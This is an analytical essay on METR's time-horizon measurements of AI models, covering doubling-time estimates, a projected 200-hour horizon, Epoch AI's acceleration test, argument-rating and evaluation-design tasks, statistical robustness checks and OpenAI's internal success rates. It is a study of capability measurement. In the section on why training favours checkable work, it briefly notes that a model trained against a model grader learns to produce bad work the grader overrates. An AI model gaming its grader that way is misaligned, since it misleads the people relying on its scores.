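In January, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that progress had sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. A work-week horizon would be around the top of the range she thought likely in January, although her forecast was for METR's older tasks.

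### The 200-hour mark

Kinniment and colleagues also calculate that the best 50% horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027 if the doubling time stays the same.

Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. Starting from a model at 40 hours in mid-November 2026, models would therefore reach 200 hours in late July 2027. They would reach it in April if the doubling time were 2.1 months, and in late October if it were 4.9 months.

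Extending the line this way assumes that growth stays exponential. METR defends this assumption on its time-horizons page. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, so small changes in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sensible reason not to estimate it, but growth could still level off.

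July 2027 matters mainly for METR's own planning. On the current trend, public models would then reach around 200 hours, the longest time horizon TH2 can measure, about eight months after the November post. Models reached TH1.1's limit of 16 hours just over three months after METR introduced it.

The same date is not a forecast of automated AI research, because a model with a 50% horizon of 200 hours would still fail half of the tasks that take a person five weeks. With the typical slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 40 hours, so it would also fail one in five week-long tasks. The trend also covers only verifiable tasks, not the choice of what to research.

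In June, METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks, although its tests had set no upper bound on the model's abilities.

Automation could also come before that date. A company might get a great deal of research out of models with much shorter horizons if its staff can divide the work into pieces and check each one.

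### Costlier tasks

Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in cost, for instance if one needs large experiments and another only a laptop. Kinniment and colleagues found that models do somewhat worse on more expensive tasks of the same length, but that the doubling times are similar.

The models are behind on costly tasks but aren't falling further behind. Suppose the best models' horizon on costly tasks is half their horizon on cheap ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, their horizon on costly tasks would match today's horizon on cheap ones in less than four months. If the doubling time on costly tasks had been twice as long, the gap would keep widening, and the overall trend would be a much weaker guide to AI research, where experiments are expensive.

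### Is this faster than before?

METR's main estimate in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months. A few months later, METR said the pace had possibly quickened to every four months in 2024. Press coverage of the November results can give the impression that hardly anything has changed, because both Newsroom America and Faisal incorrectly write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months.

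METR's estimates vary with the starting year and with the tasks. The table converts METR's January figures from days to months.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 5.3–7.3 | 3.6× |
| Original suite | since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2–6.9 | 4.6× |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5–5.3 | 6.9× |
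| Original suite | since 2024 | 3.6 months | – | 10× |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | – | 17× |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 | 10× |

The November interval excludes the long-run figure of 6.4 months, which is good evidence that models are improving faster than their 2019–2025 average. It includes 4.3, 3.6 and 2.9 months, so it is unclear whether the pace has changed since 2023 or 2024. The central estimate matches the original suite's estimate for models released since 2024.

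Changing the tasks can also shift the trend by itself. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3. The two estimates used mostly the same models. The trend became steeper mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The differences between the November estimate and the two TH1.1 figures are about as large as this shift, so they could also come from the tasks.

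Some doublings are also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes are relatively easy. Models passed through that range after GPT-4, which makes the early part of the post-2023 trend look more impressive than it was. By the same reasoning, keeping up the pace beyond 30 minutes took more improvement per doubling.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Exponential growth adds more hours with each doubling even when the doubling time stays constant, so acceleration here means that the doubling time gets shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures of ability.

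Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 50% horizon from TH1.1. Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. It built the third measure from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools.

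For the mathematics index, Epoch used a method called item response theory. The chance that a model answers a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch estimates each question's difficulty from which models get it right, not from how long humans take, so errors in METR's task lengths can't affect the result.

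Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can fit past results well but predict future ones poorly. To check for this, Epoch fitted each curve only to the earlier models' results and measured its error in predicting the results of models released over the next six months. Epoch then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test, until it had worked through the data.

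On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best.

The WeirdML result has at least two possible explanations. Progress there may really have been steady, because companies haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on work with so few attempts and no tools. Or Epoch may have missed a change of pace, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

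Epoch couldn't determine an exact growth rate, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. It couldn't isolate a cause either, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the time reasoning models appeared. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

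In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 2024. The best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April of that year, and METR's horizons began rising 40% faster in October. The November post fits this history well, because public models' horizons are doubling about as fast as METR's original suite showed for models released since 2024. A second acceleration during 2026 is possible, given the width of METR's interval, but the doubling time alone is weak evidence for one.

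### Progress on the speedruns

Speedrun scores don't depend on anyone's estimate of how long the task would take a person. METR ran the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun on Claude Opus 5.5. A strong result on the same task was a main reason METR rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1.

Opus 5.5 is a public model, but whether Mythos 5.2 counts as one is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version for general use, but with looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards should make little difference to training a small language model, so the result probably also applies to Fable 5.2. However, METR tested an early snapshot, and the released model may do better or worse.

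Anthropic, which developed both models, could edit METR's summaries of them, including phrases like "a substantial step." Such phrases also can't be converted into a doubling time.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports many public models' scores on a related contest. AI agents try to improve the optimizer, the part of a training program that updates the model's parameters. The score is how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record the agent closes. In 153 runs with 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap. Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, compared with 8% for the company's earlier GPT-5.5.

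Some of these differences come from how long the agents worked. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and GPT-5.6 Sol's lasted 6.1, but GPT-5.5's lasted only 1.1. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap, Opus 5 36%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19% and GPT-5.5 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore closed more than twice as much of the gap as GPT-5.5 by then, compared with more than four times as much over their full runs. Fable 5 made half of its gains after the first day, and its best result still fell short of the human record.

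## Can the models do research work that has no automatic check?

In a speedrun, the agent knows what it has to improve, and a timer shows whether it has succeeded. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on and whether an argument or plan is good, and no program can score those decisions. METR gave public models two tasks of this kind. In one, its staff found none of the models' work useful, though the newest models' work came much closer to being useful than that of models from a year earlier. In the other, the models did worse than people.

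### Why training favours work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it high scores, so most of the scores have to be correct, and training requires a great many of them.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 problems and lets it try each one 64 times, which makes 640,000 attempts. If a program takes one second to check an attempt, a hundred machines can check them all in under two hours. An expert who spent ten minutes checking each attempt would need more than 50 working years.

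The company could have another model mark the work, which is fast. But the model in training then learns to produce whatever gets high marks, including bad work that the marker overrates.

Choosing a research direction is even harder to check automatically. Suppose a team has three ideas, picks one and spends four months on it. The single result may reveal little about whether the team chose well, because a good idea can fail through a programming error and a poor one can succeed by luck. The team also never finds out what the other two ideas would have produced.

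Training on checkable problems also gives a model little practice at deciding what counts as success, because the checker already defines it. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model showed this weakness by choosing poor measures of success for an open-ended research task.

Some of the skill might still carry over. A model that has learned to find errors in code may also be better at finding errors in a research plan. But the early evidence was discouraging. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. A program checks only what its author thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be hard for other people to maintain.

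### Designing tests for AI

For the first judgment task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations it could use in its own research, and METR researchers scored the designs. Evaluation design is part of AI research because companies need a way to measure whether a new training method has helped.

To design a good evaluation, a model has to pick an ability worth measuring and find a task that requires it, has no shortcuts, and is hard enough not to saturate immediately. METR can check some of this by running the evaluation on a few models, but its researchers have to judge whether the ability was worth measuring.

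According to Faisal, every model scored "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores "borderline above the bar". But Newsroom America also reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which seems inconsistent with a model being above any bar.

Faisal described the designs as not good enough for METR to use, which suggests how both can be true. A design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one that a research team would spend weeks building, especially if the team has better ideas of its own. Most likely, Opus 5.5 has roughly reached that minimum, but no model has yet produced an evaluation that METR would adopt. The "not one" in the press summaries is therefore compatible with a large improvement over the year.

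Small improvements matter more when a model's designs are close to usable than when they are far from it. If all the designs are bad, reading them wastes the staff's time. If one in ten is usable and a researcher needs an hour to assess each, METR would spend about ten hours finding a usable one, which could be less time than its staff would need to write one themselves.

The grades don't show how the models compare with people, who also make mistakes. METR, for example, had to repair its own suite for TH1.1. For a fair comparison, graders would have to score human and AI designs together without knowing which were which.

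### Rating arguments

METR's other judgment task does have a human comparison. It uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The dataset is meant to help make AI better at reasoning about what the paper calls conceptual questions. These questions have no available correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing. Many come from philosophy, though the dataset also covers politics and AI safety.

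The dataset relies on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Two philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences for well-being, is correct, but they may still agree that a particular objection to it is weak. For example, the objection that the theory breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite is nearly irrelevant if the theory's defender has explicitly limited it to finite cases.

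Each item pairs a short text that defends a position with a critique of it. The model rates the critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and on six narrower points:

- centrality, meaning how much the position depends on the point under attack
- strength, meaning how successful the attack is
- correctness of the critique's claims
- clarity
- dead weight, meaning how much of the critique is beside the point
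- single issue, meaning how far the critique keeps to one objection

Cooper and colleagues rated 951 critiques of 442 positions, which came from books, philosophy coursework, magazines, blogs and other sources. Models wrote about half of the critiques.

One of the positions is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

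Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated it 0.9. The same experts rated another critique 0.95 to 1. That critique correctly locates the moral claim in the second premise, because accepting that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true means accepting her moral beliefs too.

Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset but a fairly typical kind of failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. The case also shows the danger of using a model as the grader in reinforcement learning, since training with Opus 4 in that role would have rewarded the bad critique.

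#### How the scoring works

Cooper and colleagues use two measures, and lower is better on both. The first measures how well the model's ranking of critiques of the same position matches a human rater's. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the rater. Otherwise, the loss is the difference between the rater's overall ratings of the two, so confusing a terrible critique with an excellent one adds more loss than swapping two with similar ratings. The final score averages the loss over the pairs for each position and then over all positions.

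For example, suppose a human rates three critiques 0, 0.4 and 1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The model orders only the first two incorrectly. Its loss on that pair is 0.4, so its average loss over the three pairs is about 0.13.

The second measure compares the ratings directly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses LMCA to test other models, gives the formula:

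loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

Δ is the difference between the model's value and the human's. If the human rates clarity below 0.5, only overall quality and clarity count, each with a weight of 0.5, because the other ratings mean little when the rater couldn't follow the critique.

On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on overall quality, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

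The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often split the same overall judgment differently between the two. Four people rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters can support several candidates. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

#### How well the models did

| Rater | Ranking loss | 95% margin | Weighted loss |
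|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | ±0.016 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | ±0.018 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | ±0.017 | 0.222 |
| o1 | 0.122 | ±0.021 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | ±0.024 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | ±0.024 | 0.360 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | ±0.016 | – |

These figures from Cooper and colleagues cover models only up to August 2025. GPT-5 did best, with less than half the ranking loss of random guessing. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so this kind of judgment seems to improve as models become more capable in general.

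Reasoning before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical or closely matched models, where only one model in each pair used extended reasoning. Reasoning lowered the ranking loss in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Every difference was smaller than the margin of error on either score.

Their best guess is that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. The result is some of the most direct evidence that progress on verifiable tasks may overstate progress on other tasks. But it comes from models more than a year old, and companies may have changed their training since.

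METR also used LMCA as the argument-rating task in its September evaluations. Newsroom America reports that in the November results, models were still worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. The reference ratings are therefore largely one person's judgment, and the natural human standard is how closely the other experts agree with them. The raters also discussed their largest disagreements and sometimes added revised ratings, so they probably agree with one another more than outside philosophers would. A model could therefore agree with the reference ratings less than these experts do and still match a typical philosopher.

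A model could also score well by recognizing the style of the critiques, without following their arguments. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote are almost always strong.

### Why the trends are weak

LMCA takes less work to reuse than the evaluation-design task. Once experts have rated the critiques, a program can compare any number of models with those ratings. In the design task, every new model produces new designs that METR's researchers have to read. If METR took ten designs from each of eight models and three researchers each spent an hour on every design, the grading would take 240 hours of researchers' time.

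Even LMCA was slow to build. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short, and more when they were longer. At the pace for short texts, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would have taken roughly 120 to 360 hours.

Even 856 pairs of critiques weren't enough to separate the best models. The ranking losses of GPT-5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.1 are within one another's margins of error. Testing the models on the same pairs helps somewhat, because a very hard pair raises every model's loss. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, and verbal grades such as "borderline above the bar" have no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them as METR did for verifiable tasks.

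The grading standard can also change over time. A useful evaluation has to be hard for current models, so a design that would have helped METR in 2025 might be too easy in late 2026. If graders judge designs by what METR needs at the time, the same design gets a lower grade each year, and the models appear to improve more slowly than they do. METR could have the same people grade old and new designs together with the labels removed, but this would mean more grading work. Removing the labels also might not hide much, since Cooper and colleagues found that it was often obvious when a model had written a critique.

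Changes to a dataset or its settings also make scores hard to compare. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes a version of LMCA with 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques, a different mix from the original. It also reports that a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per answer cut off most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses mid-reasoning. The researchers raised the limit to 4,096 and reran that model on a smaller set of 118 positions. A chart combining scores from these tests could show a trend that had little to do with the models' judgment.

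LMCA will also become less informative as models approach the level of its raters. A model that notices something Cooper missed gets a worse score for disagreeing with her. She rechecked her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, which should have caught some of her mistakes but couldn't catch those the models shared.

As with the speedrun, companies could train on LMCA, and their models might then learn only to predict how a handful of people rate critiques. Rating someone else's objection is also a narrower skill than thinking of a good one, and neither is the same as deciding what to study.

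METR researcher Matt Putz expects such trends to stay hard to establish, and these problems are consistent with that. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

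## How much do the figures depend on statistical choices?

METR can't fit a trend to its judgment tasks, so its numerical evidence of rapid progress comes mainly from the verifiable ones. Making different but reasonable statistical choices can move the strongest models' time horizons by a third or more, but it changes the doubling time much less, at least on TH1.1.

### Horizons and doubling times

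Suppose three models, each the best of its time and released eight months apart, have horizons of one, four and 16 hours. The horizon quadruples every eight months, so the doubling time is four months. The table shows what METR would find if it made either of two errors in its task lengths.

| | Start | 8 months | 16 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct task lengths | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 4 months |
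| Every length twice too long | 2 h | 8 h | 32 h | 4 months |
| Error grows with length | 1 h | 8 h | 64 h | 2.7 months |

In the third row, METR estimates the length of one-hour tasks correctly but puts four-hour tasks at eight hours and 16-hour tasks at 64 hours. The horizon then appears to double three times every eight months instead of twice.

In general, suppose that

recorded length = c × (true length)^k

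The constant c cancels out when METR compares one model with another, as in the second row, but k does not. The true doubling time is k times the measured one, and k is 1.5 in the third row.

A milder error of this kind would have a modest effect on the November estimate. If METR's task lengths were correct for one-hour tasks but double the true length for 40-hour tasks, k would be about 1.19. The true doubling time would then be 4.3 months rather than the measured 3.6, which is still within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

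### Changing the curve and the tasks

The post by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. METR's March note on TH1.1 shows how much such checks can matter for a single model. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on the assumptions because it had the longest horizon at the time.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual S-shaped curve. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task distorted the curve less. Several had no fixed formula and followed the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

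To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The version with a shared slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, so METR's published figure of 12 hours was probably somewhat high.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, and a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by at most 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

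Almost all of that drop comes from the RE-Bench machine learning problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

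METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Errors in the human times

METR estimated in March that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third of the task's true length and three times that length. For researchers' estimates of the length, the 80% range is wider, at a factor of about four in either direction. Averaging several attempts at the same task reduces the error. By METR's figures, the average of three successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases.

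Even random errors in recorded task lengths can bias the results. Suppose the hardest tasks in a suite all take eight hours, but METR records half of them as four-hour tasks and half as 16-hour tasks. A model that passes half of them will seem to pass half of 16-hour tasks. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, and the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks.

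METR tried two ways of measuring this effect. First, it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Then it used simulation extrapolation: it added more noise to the task lengths, observed how much the horizons rose, and projected backwards to estimate what they would be with no noise.

This second method reduced the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. Estimates from four curves ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, a narrower range than before the adjustment. On the private tasks alone, they ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

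METR warns against relying on these numbers. When it added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. Projecting that relationship backwards to correct for the existing noise therefore can't be precise.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November, included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and doubling times. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by only 14%, which makes little practical difference for Opus 4.6, whose interval was already very wide.

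A systematic error is more serious because it doesn't average out over many tasks. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for such an error, based on how much people's times usually differ. METR's March figures imply a similar spread, a factor of about 2.2.

Correcting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, while METR thought noise might be inflating the horizon of Opus 4.6 enough to justify cutting it by 25–40%. Multiplying the two corrections together gives a net change between a 23% decrease and a 10% increase. This calculation is rough because the corrections may overlap, but it is a reason not to adopt either one alone.

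#### Why the doubling time moves less

Comparing two models shows why the doubling time moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out about 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in that period, or once every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, the horizon doubled 7.0 times, or once every 5.0 months. Cutting the newest horizon by more than a third therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about 9%.

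Errors in the horizons still matter for predicting when models will reach a particular task length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at METR's current rate. If METR's horizons were wrong by that much, models could reach 200 hours in March or December 2027 instead of July.

The doubling time could change more if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which is the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the people who did the one-hour tasks were typical, but those who did tasks that typically take 16 hours were twice as fast. METR would record the longer tasks as taking eight hours, so the four doublings from one hour to 16 would appear as three. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be 2.7 months, and progress would be faster than METR reports.

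To test for this bias, one would need to know which contractors did which tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In January, METR wrote that some kind of spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better. It had kept the simpler curve partly to keep the method easy to understand.

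Nguyen and Fithian tried splines in October on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 models. In their first version, a model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability and β is a slope shared by all the models. The spline, f, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It never falls as tasks get longer, but it can rise faster at some task lengths than at others. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line.

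Their second version uses item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's mathematics index. It gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

In this version, two one-hour tasks can differ in how hard they are for AI, tasks from the same family can be hard or easy together, and a model's repeated runs on a task can tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, models would have had the same result on every run for about 60% of the tasks they tried, but the actual figure was 83%. Extra runs on the same task therefore add much less information than independent runs would, and METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

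Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions did better than the shared-slope formula on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide, so the splines don't justify revising the recent horizons by much.

The older models' horizons change because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their formulas don't use release dates, so the trend isn't built into them.

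They also found that the models' abilities, α, closely match METR's published horizons once both are on comparable scales, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect. METR's horizons match these abilities more closely than they match the corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its software tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense. This supports the overall trend, but not a literal reading of the horizons in the flat region.

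### What scale should capability have?

Ability on this scale closely tracks the logarithm of METR's horizons, so it has risen in roughly a straight line while the horizons have grown exponentially. The same results look like steady progress on one chart and explosive growth on the other. This leads to the more basic objection that AI capability has no natural scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements.

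The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. In hours, that single update was a larger advance than all the progress before it, from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was about one and a quarter, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Being able to handle a document twice as long doesn't make a translator twice as good, and likewise few people would accept the comparison in hours as a measure of how much better Opus 4.6 is.

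Item response theory gives each doubling of a model's horizon a consistent meaning within the test. With a shared slope of 0.6, a doubling multiplies the model's odds of success on any task by about 1.8 (e^0.6). But no measurement shows that multiplying the odds by 1.8 always represents the same improvement in capability, or that it is equally valuable to someone using the model. Researchers can therefore agree on which of two models is better without being able to determine how much better it is.

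The objection is a reason not to say that AI capability in general is growing exponentially, or that one model is twice as capable as another. It also makes claims of acceleration harder to interpret, because a line that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another. Epoch's finding that progress sped up in 2024 therefore applies only to the particular scores it studied.

METR's central numerical claim is more modest. It is that the length of verifiable tasks public models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured in hours, a real unit that indicates how large a piece of work someone could give a model. The objection therefore doesn't affect the doubling time, the ranking of models, or the projection of when they will reach 200 hours.

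The time a task takes people is a useful scale for measuring AI only where it predicts how difficult the task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but poorly among those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant work. The case for measuring AI in hours is therefore much stronger for software than for work in general.

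### Do the checks apply to TH2?

METR's March note and Nguyen and Fithian's paper both analyse TH1.1. ErnestScribbler analyses METR's long-running chart of horizons against release dates, so the reassuring figure of less than 10% isn't a specific test of the November estimate. Errors in task lengths are also most likely to matter in TH2, because its human times are mostly estimates and its tasks are longer.

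A mismatch between the task lengths in the two suites could make progress look faster than it is. Suppose TH2's lengths are 50% too long relative to TH1.1's, and that the newest models' horizons depend on TH2 while those of models from a year earlier depend on TH1.1. The newest horizons would then be too long by almost 0.6 of a doubling, and a doubling time that looked like 3.6 months over that year would really be about 4.4 months.

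Only a much larger error would make the rapid growth disappear. For the true doubling time to be seven months, METR's original estimate, the newest horizons would have to be about three times too long relative to those of a year earlier. METR's estimates for individual tasks can easily be that far off, but the estimates for most of the long tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction. The conclusion that public models are improving quickly on verifiable tasks therefore seems fairly safe, though any particular model's horizon in hours is less certain.

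The projection for July 2027 is also less certain than the recent trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four reasonable models of progress that fit the TH1.1 data about equally well. They give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. METR's own comparison of curves favoured an exponential, but it only covered AI models released up to March 2025.

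TH2 might contain another flat region like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1. If difficulty barely rose between, say, 50 and 150 hours, a small improvement in the models would triple their horizons and look like a sudden acceleration. If it rose unusually steeply, steady improvement would look like a slowdown. Checks that assume a straight line would miss either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time.

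## Do the results match real research work?

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon only measures how models do on tasks that METR chose, which have clear instructions and a way to score the result. Much of the work inside an AI company has neither. OpenAI's published figures show that its agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them far less often than METR's time horizons would suggest.

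### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explained the approach. OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent judged whether each attempt had succeeded. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 57% (40 out of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also easier to check, so OpenAI's data may share some of the benchmarks' bias towards verifiable work.

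OpenAI updated its method for a second report on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

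By METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the typical slope of 0.6 should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed about half those shares or less.

These rates are for unaided work, and agents do better with help. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing, since a researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

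The distinction helps explain why OpenAI could also announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that description and still fail most of the long tasks it attempts alone.

### Which tasks researchers hand over

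Success varies greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems. The figure was 25% for work on inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring tasks may tend to be shorter, which could explain some of the difference.

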